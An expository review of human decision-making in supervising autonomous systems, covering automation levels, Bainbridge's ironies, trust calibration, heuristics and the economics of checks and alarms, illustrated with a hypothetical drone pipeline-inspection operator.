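# Features of Human Decision-Making That Matter for Designing Trusted Autonomous Systems

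## What the operator of an autonomous system has to do

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. An autopilot that flies most of a route, a car that steers itself on a motorway and a software agent that writes and runs code are all autonomous to some degree. Nearly all such systems still involve an operator, the person who picks the destination, watches the road or reads the code before it goes live, and takes over when the machine fails. The operator may be a pilot, driver, clinician or programmer. Operators have limited attention, rely on mental shortcuts and only partly understand the machine, and a design that ignores these limits can fail even when every component works as specified.

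Most of the research began under the older name of automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing on its own a job that a human used to do. *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Scholz and Reid, 2018) sets a stricter requirement for autonomy. An autonomous agent must act in an environment and also withstand what the environment does to it, so an agent destroyed by its own first action would not qualify. An automatic valve opens at a set pressure, which its operator can look up in the manual. A machine that chooses its own means to a goal may do things that no manual lists, so its operator has to rely more on judgment.

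### From doing the work to overseeing it

An imaginary gas company has 400 kilometres of pipeline. Its inspectors used to drive along the line to check it. Now eight drones photograph it, and one operator in a control room reviews the results. On a typical day the drones photograph 1,000 stretches of pipe, two of which have a real fault, such as a leak or a patch of corrosion. The base rate of faults (the share of stretches that have one) is therefore 0.2 per cent. The software flags about forty stretches as suspect, so even when it catches both faults, about nineteen in twenty flags are false.

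The operator now supervises drones instead of inspecting pipe. In the morning, the operator sets goals, such as which sections to cover first and how low the drones may fly. During the day, the operator monitors the drones by following them on a map and looking through the images they send back. Some steps, such as sending out a repair crew, need the operator's approval. If a drone loses its position signal or meets a gust it cannot handle, the operator has to fly it by hand.

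Supervising an autonomous system can mean approving its actions or watching for a reason to intervene. When a system dispatches crews, for example, the company may require approval, so that no crew leaves until the operator agrees. Engineers call this "human in the loop". In the other arrangement, "human on the loop", crews leave unless the operator stops them. Abbass and colleagues note that this is attractive because one person can oversee more machines. An overloaded operator who has to approve each action holds up the work or starts agreeing without looking, while one who only watches lets errors through. In that case, nothing on the screen records that a decision was missed.

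### Stages and levels of automation

A machine can take over more of some parts of a task than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that a designer can automate into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. On the pipeline, a drone that finds the pipe and keeps it in frame automates the acquisition of information. Software that compares today's thermal image with last month's and marks a cold patch, a possible sign of escaping gas, automates analysis. A program that recommends closing a valve instead of sending a crew automates the choice of action, and a motor that turns the valve automates its execution.

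Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the choice of action, the paper uses a ten-point scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the operator. An operator who does nothing therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

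Parasuraman and colleagues propose choosing among these options mainly by their effects on the person. They ask how a design affects mental workload, skill and situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). They also ask whether it makes the person complacent, meaning that they check the machine less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes are secondary criteria. This order is unusual for an engineering method, and the reasons for it go back to an argument from the early 1980s.

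### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) writes about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not they suit a person or make up a sensible job. In practice, the operator must monitor the automatic system and take over (or call someone more experienced) when it goes wrong.

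Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge reports that experienced process operators bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Something has usually gone wrong by the time operators take over, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but have neither.

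Diagnosis suffers in the same way. People retrieve knowledge easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need a current sense of what the plant is doing. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this up. Someone who must act on an alarm within a minute has no time to do so and acts on very little information. Later writers describe a person in this position as "out of the loop", meaning that they have lost situation awareness or skill because the machine has been doing the work.

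Monitoring is harder than it might seem. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance (attention sustained over time to detect rare events) for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms are therefore needed to detect these events, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

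Bainbridge's last point, about judgement, applies most directly to machines that make decisions. A company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, using more variables, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task" and asks on what basis people can approve a decision if their judgement was too weak to make it.

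She did not conclude that plants should return to manual control. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For slower processes, she suggests that operators take manual control for part of each shift or practice on a simulator, and that machines fail obviously instead of compensating for a growing problem and hiding it. The systems that need an operator least often may need the most spending on operator training.

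Bainbridge reports no experiment of her own and relies on other people's studies and on plants she knew. Her argument is hard to fault if one accepts that unused skills fade and that attention to rare events lapses. How fast this happens, and whether a varied control-room job slows it, can only be settled by measurement, and the half-hour figure comes from monitoring tasks much simpler than most real work. She also cites a study, reported by Arye Ephrath in 1980, in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Requiring a person to approve each action can have the same effect.

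### Trust, reliance and calibration

Operators cannot check everything, so they have to decide when to leave the machine alone. Trust is an operator's expectation that the system will do what is needed when the outcome matters and is uncertain. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, reached a similar definition after reviewing a literature in which trust could mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. They treat it as an attitude. The operator's beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which makes the operator more or less inclined to use the machine.

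Reliance is what the operator then does: leaving a task to the system or accepting its output. It needs a separate word because the two come apart. An operator may trust an autopilot and have no time to engage it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, cite experiments in which people reported high trust and still chose manual control, and others in which people who reported low trust leaned on a poor system, particularly under heavy workload. Workload does not always push that way, however. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the assigning when loads were light and overrode it when loads were heavy. (Readers who go on to the research papers should know that some authors, as Drnec and colleagues explain, use "reliance" only for accepting a machine's silence as a sign that all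 is well, and "compliance" for acting on its alarms.)

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, and means how far it deserves trust given what it can do and under which conditions. Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and how well the system performs. Lee and See add a finer measure, resolution, which is how closely trust follows changes in capability. If the pipeline drones perform well in dry weather and badly in fog, an operator who trusts them moderately every day may trust them the right amount on average, but too little in dry weather and too much in fog.

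How reliable a machine must be before it makes sense to rely on it depends on what the operator stands to gain and lose. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) models trust as a game in which a person who delegates gains G if the other party delivers and loses R if it does not, while a person who declines to delegate gets zero. The other party in the game may be tempted to cheat. A drone has no temptations, so we can instead use a probability p that it performs correctly. Delegating then produces a gain on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)R, which means p must be greater than R/(G + R). If the loss from missing a fault is a thousand times the gain from skipping one check, the software's "clear" verdicts must be right slightly more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Software that called every stretch of this pipeline clear would be right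 99.8 per cent of the time and would never find a leak, so the operator needs to know the base rate and the stakes to interpret an accuracy figure.

In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways of getting this wrong. Misuse is relying on a system when one should not. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a malfunctioning navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. Disuse is failing to rely on a system when one should. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. This was disuse if the automatic controls ran the process better than the operators did. The grid below, which Abbass and colleagues derive from experiments by Mary Dzindolet and others, shows how the terms relate.

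| | Operator trusts the machine | Operator distrusts the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine performs better than the operator | Appropriate reliance | Disuse |
| Operator performs better than the machine | Misuse | Appropriate self-reliance |

The grid assumes that people act on their trust, which, as the experiments above suggest, they do only some of the time.

Parasuraman and Riley hold designers partly responsible for how operators use automation. They trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without regard to the base rate. The pipeline operator who sees nineteen false flags in twenty has a reason to stop looking. They also use the term "abuse" for automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which makes the operator's role a by-product of the automation. Bainbridge makes the same complaint about leaving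 operators with whatever tasks remain after automation.

### Four features of the operator

Attention is limited, so an operator of eight drones who studies the images from one sees less of the other seven. Attention also weakens over time when little happens, which is known as the problem of vigilance.

A heuristic is a quick rule of judgement that uses little of the available information, such as "this drone was right yesterday, so it is right today". Heuristics save effort and often give good answers, but they go wrong when conditions change in a way the rule doesn't account for.

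Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to omission errors, when the operator misses a leak because the software did not flag it, and to commission errors, when the operator sends a crew to dig up sound pipe because the software flagged a leak there.

A mental model is the operator's understanding of how a system works, which the operator uses to predict what the system will do and where it will fail. This understanding is always incomplete. For example, the drones detect only the cold patch that a gas leak leaves on the ground. An operator who believes they detect the gas itself will trust them even on days when they cannot detect a leak.

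### Where the phrase "trusted autonomy" comes from

According to Abbass and colleagues, Michael Huhns and Duncan Buell coined the term "trusted autonomy" in 2002 and applied it to software agents on the Internet. Australian defence scientists later applied it to many kinds of machines. They held an invitational symposium in July 2015, and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group paid to make the 2018 volume edited by Abbass and colleagues free to read. According to its preface, the volume aims to connect robotics and artificial intelligence with the study of trust by psychologists, philosophers and others. In the foreword, Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's chief defence scientist, asks why robots are not more common in society and lists people's inability to trust them as one possible reason.

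Not everyone in the field accepts that trust can apply to machines. The 2015 paper reserves the word for relationships in which both sides understand what trust is, and holds that people only have confidence in today's machines. Most experimental research follows Lee and See's looser usage, which lets researchers measure trust without settling what a machine understands.

### What each kind of evidence can show

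Theory can explain why an operator with limited time would skip a check and predict what would make skipping more likely, but it seldom gives the size of the effect. Laboratory experiments can measure the size, and they can also identify a cause because the experimenter changes one thing at a time. However, their participants are often students working for an hour with nothing at stake, on tasks where faults are far more common than on a real pipeline. Studies of people using real systems have experienced operators and real consequences, but workload, training and equipment tend to vary together, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. Accident investigators can reconstruct minute by minute what a crew saw and did, but not how many other crews did the same and landed safely. Surveys and interviews record what operators believe about their machines and why they say they use them.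 They are the best available way to learn about operators' mental models, but a poor way to estimate how often operators check their machines.

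## Theory: limited attention, heuristics and the cost of checking

### Bounded rationality

In a textbook model of rational choice, a person lists every option, works out the likely results of each and picks the best. The American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that nobody has enough time, information or computing power to do this. He called reasoning within those limits bounded rationality. People often cope by satisficing, or accepting the first option that meets a standard they have set for what is good enough. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) traces the idea to Simon's 1947 work on administration.

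The operator of the pipeline drones has to satisfice, because looking closely at 1,000 stretches of pipe for one minute each would take almost 17 hours. The operator might instead accept every stretch that the software has not flagged and whose image looks normal at a glance. This standard is sensible for someone with only one shift, but it leaves most of the machine's output unchecked.

People mainly run short of attention. Wang and Pinto describe an early theory in which all tasks draw on a single pool of attention. In the theory that now prevails, there are several pools, with separate ones for seeing and hearing, for example. On that view, reading thermal images competes with following drones on a map because both use vision, and a designer can ease the load by having some warnings read aloud. Harold Pashler's bottleneck theory, however, holds that people can choose only one response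 at a time, so an operator would have to finish deciding what to do about an image before choosing how to respond to a spoken warning.

### Two views of heuristics

Simon's account leaves open how well people's shortcuts work. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman looked for cases where these shortcuts fail. Kahneman later reviewed this work with Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts on the job, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The paper describes the first of these studies, from 1969, which asked statisticians and methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases an experiment needs. The respondents followed their intuitions and got it wrong, although they knew the relevant rules.

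Kahneman explains many such errors by substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one. When told that Julie, a university student, read fluently at age four, most people guess that her grade average is about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. A drone operator who should ask "How likely is the software to be wrong about this stretch?" may likewise answer "Has it been wrong lately?"

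People also skip checks that take almost no effort. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but that would make the total $1.20; the ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report error rates of about 50 per cent at Harvard, MIT and Princeton and up to 90 per cent at less selective universities. A few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake. Little depended on the answer, so the puzzle shows how readily people accept a plausible first answer, but not how they behave when a mistake has serious consequences.

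In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" but warned of "severe and systematic errors". The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects that this measures people against the rules of logic and probability instead of asking how well a shortcut works where people use it. He and Daniel Goldstein studied the recognition heuristic, in which a person who has to say which of two cities is larger, and has heard of only one, picks that one. The shortcut works because large cities get talked about more, and it fails where the better-known city is smaller. Ignoring information can even improve predictions, since someone who weighs ten clues after seeing only a few dozen cases will mistake coincidences for patterns. A drone operator who follows the rule "check the images when there is fog" may do better than one who tries to weigh everything, provided that fog causes most of the errors.

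The two sides would give a designer different advice. Tversky and Kahneman told researchers to stop guessing sample sizes and calculate them, and the equivalent here is to take the judgement away from the operator. Gigerenzer's approach suggests changing what the operator sees so that a simple rule works, for example by putting the fog reading next to each image. Both sides, however, expect trouble when someone learns a shortcut under one set of conditions and keeps using it under another. Autonomous systems create this problem often, because a software update can change which images the machine gets wrong without changing anything on the operator's screen.

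### When an operator's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began working together. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if it seemed to work. Other researchers in his tradition had found nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first the nurses could not say how. Kahneman had once assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army. He felt sure he understood each one, but the results from officer school showed his assessments were almost worthless.

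Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and develops only under two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them, with quick and clear feedback. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, the second condition depends on the first, because experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein also note that people often feel sure because their information is consistent, even when it is flimsy. An operator's confidence that they can tell when a drone is wrong is therefore weak evidence that they can.

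Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environment" for a setting in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid and examined their tongues to confirm it. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so spread the disease to them.

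The pipeline is a milder example of a wicked environment. When the software flags a stretch and a crew digs there, the operator soon learns whether the flag was correct. But nobody digs where the software found nothing, so a missed leak may stay hidden for months. The operator can become good at recognising false flags while learning nothing about missed faults. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and consider it normal in professional work. The company could correct the imbalance by sending crews to a random sample of unflagged stretches and giving the operator the results within days.

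Supervising good machines is also difficult because they tend to outperform people in conditions that make their work hard for people to check. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, between human judgement and mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 and the clinicians in eight, with no clear difference in the rest. Kahneman and Klein expect machines to do better when cues are weak, because machines apply them consistently, and when a task is so regular that a person's occasional lapse decides the result. An operator has little skill for checking the machine when cues are weak, and rarely sees an error to learn from when the task is very regular. Kahneman and Klein still want people to supervise algorithms, mainly to notice when conditions have changed, but they acknowledge that supervisors tend to become passive.

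### When a check pays

A skilled operator with reliable information still has to decide whether to use it. Let p be the probability that the machine has made an error in a given case, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error goes through and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the average loss is p × L. With a check, the operator pays c every time and still suffers the errors that the check misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. Checking is the cheaper policy when

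c + p(1 − d)L < pL, or more simply p × d × L > c.

The National Research Council's *Human Elements of Team Decision Making* (2014), a report from a US scientific advisory body, gives similar advice about information in general. Decision-makers should weigh the cost of information against the benefit of being able to change their choice, and should not gather it if they would choose the same thing regardless. An operator who will approve the machine's output whatever the check shows has a d of zero.

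Suppose the drones plan their own flights and the operator can review each plan before take-off. A review costs $2 of the operator's time and finds 80 per cent of bad plans. If one plan in 100 is bad, a review pays only when a bad plan would cost more than $2 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $250. The operator should let through a plan that at worst means repeating a $150 flight, but should review one that passes close to a power line, where a crash would cost $10,000. If the drones improve until only one plan in 1,000 is bad, the threshold rises to $2,500. As the drones improve, some reviews are no longer worth their cost, and a competent operator will drop them.

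Besides wages, c should include the risk of missing something on the other seven drones, which the operator is not watching while reviewing a plan. An operator with an hour for 100 plans has time for only 30 two-minute reviews, even if all 100 plans satisfy the rule. The best policy is then to review the 30 plans with the highest p × d × L. The other 70 go unreviewed because of the workload, which the company controls.

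The simple rule also leaves out the harm a check can do. If the operator wrongly rejects 2 per cent of good plans, and each wrong rejection causes $100 in delays, the average review costs almost $2 more and the threshold rises from $250 to about $500.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, found a case in which human judgement made the result worse. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University judged whether factory items were defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen and a red or green signal from a simulated classifier. Douer and Meyer measured sensitivity, the distance between the average readings for defective and intact items, in standard deviations. Half the students had a hard version of the task, in which their sensitivity without the classifier was 1. The better of two classifiers had a sensitivity of 2.3, but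 these students reached only 2.0 with its help, so they would have done better to follow it and ignore the rectangle. They were doing a simple task for a small payment, so the effect may differ in size in a control room. But the same thing can happen wherever people are much weaker judges than the machine and do not realise it.

Under the rule, designers can make more checks worthwhile by lowering c or raising d. A flight plan drawn on a map, with the distance to the nearest obstacle shown, takes less time to review than a list of coordinates and exposes more mistakes. In Bainbridge's "impossible task", d is close to zero, so requiring approval costs money and catches almost no mistakes.

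### What operators can learn about the error rate

Applying the rule requires a value for p, and operators often have only their own experience to go on. If one plan in 100 is bad, about 60 per cent of operators (0.99⁵⁰) would see no bad plan in their first 50, and some of them would conclude that the drones do not make errors. If p were zero, no check would be worth making, however large the loss. About 31 per cent of operators would see exactly one bad plan and might estimate p at 2 per cent, twice the true figure. Counting errors in 50 plans cannot give the correct estimate of 1 per cent, because each error changes the estimate by two percentage points.

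These figures also hold only if every error is detected. An operator who reviews all 50 plans, with an 80 per cent chance of spotting each bad one, has about a 67 per cent chance of finding none. An operator who stops reviewing may not discover any errors until a drone crashes. An operator needs about 300 consecutive error-free plans to be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1 per cent.

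People in experiments often make the opposite mistake. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments in which people underestimated a machine's reliability and so overestimated p. Barg-Walkow and Rogers, for instance, gave everyone in a simulated warehouse an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time, but told different groups that the figure was 60, 75 or 90 per cent. The groups told 60 or 75 per cent underestimated its reliability, while the group told 90 per cent came closer to the true figure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people expect machines to be perfect and give each error too much weight.

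All operators soon notice when an aid is wrong a quarter of the time, but most can work for weeks without noticing an error rate of one in 100 or less. Operators of very reliable systems may therefore underestimate p until the first error and overestimate it afterwards. The warehouse experiment cannot test whether operators underestimate p before the first error, because its participants met errors too often.

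The company is better placed to estimate p because it can combine the records of every operator and flight. A designer can display this estimate on the screen, with the number of cases it is based on and separate estimates for conditions such as fog.

### When low checking counts as complacency

Operators who rarely check an automated system are not necessarily complacent, because infrequent checks may be reasonable when errors are rare and the stakes are low. The psychologist Neville Moray made this point in response to researchers who inferred complacency from missed faults. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults while looking elsewhere. Moray argued that to show complacency, researchers must first establish how often an ideal operator would check, and then show that the real operator checked less often.

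Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply such a standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable divided their attention less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with blaming complacency for these participants' poor monitoring.

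In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the checking rule a lower p makes each check less valuable. Either result can follow, depending on the assumptions. If each look takes effort and finding a fault late does little extra harm, it makes sense to look less often at a reliable machine. If someone must catch a fault within ten seconds, they have to look about every ten seconds, even if faults occur once a year. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends on the model of the task as well as on what the operator did.

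Whether a check is worth making also depends on whose losses count. Suppose that a bad flight plan costs the company $5,000, while the operator expects only a reprimand and would pay $100 to avoid it. A review is worth 0.01 × 0.8 × 5,000 = $40 to the company and 80 cents to the operator. If the review takes effort the operator values at $2, skipping it is rational for the operator but bad for the company. When the loss falls on people living near the pipeline, even the company may have too little reason to insist on checks. Unlike pilots and drivers, someone who supervises drones from a control room would not be in the crash. Kahneman and Klein observe that the experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, and suggest that direct personal risk is part of the reason.

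Moray's argument is also stronger when the operator cannot know p. An operator who has seen 50 good plans and starts checking less is responding sensibly to the evidence, and the fault lies with a company that had better records and did not share them. This excuse does not apply to an operator who knows that one plan in 20 is bad in fog and still approves every plan on a foggy day.

The defence applies to people who choose to look less, not to an operator who looks at the screen and takes nothing in. People who are weighing costs should check more when the stakes or the known error rate go up. Someone whose attention has lapsed probably won't, so this difference can help to tell the two apart. The defence is also weaker when the stakes are high. If an error costs $1 million, and a check still costs $2 and finds 80 per cent of errors, checking pays unless p is below one in 400,000. An operator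 would need to see about 1.2 million cases without an error to be 95 per cent confident that p is that low.

Designers and managers should find out why operators check too little before trying to make them check more. Telling operators to be more careful won't help much if their pay depends on how many flights they approve. The company could count review time as productive work or give each operator fewer drones.

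### What an alarm is worth

An alarm lets operators spend their checks where p is high. Suppose that each drone carries a warning light for a failing motor, and that a motor is failing on one flight in 1,000. The light comes on in 95 per cent of those flights, but also in 5 per cent of flights with a sound motor. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the motor is failing when the light is on:

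(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of flights. Out of 100,000 flights, 100 have a failing motor, and the light comes on in 95 of them. The other 99,900 have a sound motor, and the light comes on in 4,995 of them. So 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about one in 54. Gigerenzer has long argued that people reason better with counts like these than with percentages. A designer who follows him would tell operators that about one alarm in 54 is real, rather than that the light is "95 per cent accurate".

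An operator has good reason to doubt any single alarm but would be wrong to ignore it. The table applies the checking rule to the alarm, assuming a check that costs $2 and finds 80 per cent of failing motors.

| Situation | Chance that the motor is failing | A check pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| No warning light fitted | 1 in 1,000 | $2,500 |
| Light on | about 1 in 54 | about $134 |
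| Light off | about 1 in 19,000 | about $47,500 |

If a motor failure costs $10,000, an operator without a warning light should check the motor on every flight. Over 1,000 flights, this costs $2,000 and prevents $8,000 of losses on average, a net gain of $6,000. With the light, the operator checks only on the 51 or so flights when it comes on. These checks cost about $100 and prevent $7,600 of losses, a net gain of about $7,500, so the light is worth about $1,500 per 1,000 flights. If a failure costs $100,000, the operator should check every motor whether the light is on or off. The light is then worth nothing by the National Research Council's test, unless it also helps the operator find the fault.

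Detecting more failing motors would hardly make alarms more believable. Even if the light came on for every failing motor, only one alarm in 51 would be real. If false alarms fell from 5 per cent of sound flights to 0.1 per cent, almost half of alarms would be real. Designers who want operators to take alarms seriously should therefore reduce false alarms first. A better sensor can do this without missing more failing motors, but raising the threshold on the existing sensor will make it miss more.

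Douer and Meyer give the standard formula for the best threshold. It specifies how many times more likely a reading must be from a faulty motor than from a sound one before a response is justified:

threshold = (chance of no fault / chance of a fault) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a motor is failing on one flight in 1,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 1. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the threshold should be about 10. A designer who copies a threshold from a product where misses are more or less serious relative to false alarms may therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

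The base rate also matters when interpreting experiments. In Douer and Meyer's study, 40 per cent of the items were defective. The better classifier detected 87 per cent of defects and wrongly flagged 13 per cent of intact items, so 82 per cent of its red signals were correct. If only one item in 1,000 were defective, about one in 150 of its red signals would be correct. Students who learn to trust a red signal in the laboratory are therefore relying on a much more accurate signal than the same device would give in a control room.

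### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

Some researchers, including Joachim Meyer, reserve "reliance" for trusting an alarm system's silence and call acting on its alarms "compliance". Douer and Meyer describe the two as somewhat independent and influenced by different factors.

The motor warning shows why this makes sense. If the designer halves the rate of false alarms, one alarm in 27 is real instead of one in 54, while the chance of a failing motor when the light is off stays at about one in 19,000. If the share of failing motors that the light misses doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance of a failing motor when the light is off also doubles, to about one in 9,500, but the share of alarms that are real hardly changes. A well-informed operator would respond to false alarms by complying less with alarms, and to missed faults by relying less on the light being off. Real operators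 may not keep the two so separate, since someone tired of false alarms may stop trusting the whole system. Experiments on alarms can test this.

Designers should balance false alarms against misses according to what the operator is doing. Operators who are busy with other work need to be able to assume that no alarm means no problem, so the system should miss very little, even if that means more false alarms. Each alarm should then be quick to check, for instance because the motor's temperature record opens with it. If the expected response is disruptive, such as landing the drone in a field, false alarms have to be rare. One system can meet both needs by issuing cautions, which need only a glance, and separate warnings, which require action.

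A company that wants to know how its operators use the alarms should measure separately how quickly they respond to an alarm and how often they inspect a motor while the light is off. Douer and Meyer use a finer measure. They compare how much evidence of their own people require before calling an item defective when the signal is red and when it is green. People who require the same amount in both cases are ignoring the signal. A larger difference means they give the signal more weight, and comparing it with the best possible difference shows whether they give the signal too much weight or too little.

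## Theory: how trust and mental models form and change

Operators seldom know a machine's error rate well enough to calculate when to check it, so they go by an impression of how much supervision it needs. Theories of trust describe how this impression forms and changes. Much of it comes from the operator's understanding of the machine, which theories of mental models describe.

### What trust rests on

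Lee and See sort the evidence for trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does and has done. A pipeline operator who remembers that the drones found all four leaks last winter is relying on performance. Process is how the machine works, such as comparing today's thermal image with last month's. Purpose is why the designers built it. The company bought the drones to find leaks, which gives an operator some reason to trust them with that job but not with spotting landslips.

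People also reason from one kind of evidence to another. Someone who understands thermal comparison can predict that it will work poorly on a frosty morning without having seen it fail. Trust falls when the evidence conflicts, for example if managers call the drones a safety measure but set them to skip difficult stretches to save time. Trust is also fragile when it rests on a good record alone, because the operator has no way to explain the first miss. An operator who understands the method may blame the frost and keep trusting the drones in mild weather.

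Researchers disagree about which evidence people base their trust on first. The psychologist Bonnie Muir expected operators to trust a machine first for its predictability, then for its dependability, and finally out of faith. Her 1996 experiments with Neville Moray, on a simulated pasteurising plant, suggested the reverse order. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with undergraduates and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. Lee and See had already suggested that there is no fixed order and that people use whatever evidence they have. For example, a new operator who has read the brochure but never seen a flight would start with the system's purpose. Their view is plausible, but almost any result would fit it.

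Operators may base their trust in a machine on its category or reputation ("the last drones from this maker were good"), or on a feeling such as unease, rather than on reasoning. Lee and See think feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. They cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

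Trust can match performance on average without following changes in it, as with the operator who trusts the drones equally in fog and in dry weather. Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular moment. The drones may hold their course to within a metre while the detection software misses one leak in five. An operator who trusts both equally will either waste time checking flight paths or miss leaks. If fog comes down at noon, trust in the images should fall at noon, not at the end of the week. People can make some of these distinctions. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

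### How a fault changes trust

In 1992, John Lee and Moray published a study in which people ran a simulated pasteurising plant and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings. With the products multiplied out, it is:

trust now = 0.570 × earlier trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × earlier fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × earlier performance.

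"Earlier" means one step back. Performance is what the operator and machine achieve together, as a percentage of the best possible. The fault term is a code for how far the machine departs from the operator's setting: 1 stands for 15 per cent, 2 for 20, 3 for 30 and 4 for 35. The first term carries over 57 per cent of earlier trust, so trust changes gradually. The earlier fault has a plus sign because earlier trust already includes the drop that the fault caused, and this term cancels part of that drop.

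Suppose the equation applied to the drones, with each flight as one step. Flights normally reach 80 per cent of the best possible performance. On flight 3, a drone strays 30 per cent from its set height, and performance falls to 60 per cent.

| Flight | Fault code | Performance | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 80 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 80 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 80 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 5.1 |
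| 4 | 0 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 80 | 8.5 |

For flight 3, the sum is 0.570 × 8.1 − 0.740 × 3 + 0.062 × 60 − 0.013 × 80, or about 5.1. One good flight restores most of the lost trust, but trust on flight 4 is still 0.8 points lower than it would have been without the fault.

A lasting fault damages trust more. If the drone kept straying by 30 per cent and performance stayed at 60, predicted trust would settle at about 3.7. If the operator learned to correct for the error and brought performance back to 80, predicted trust would settle at about 6.0. Lee and See report that trust in the experiments followed this pattern, falling during a lasting fault until people understood it and learned to work around it.

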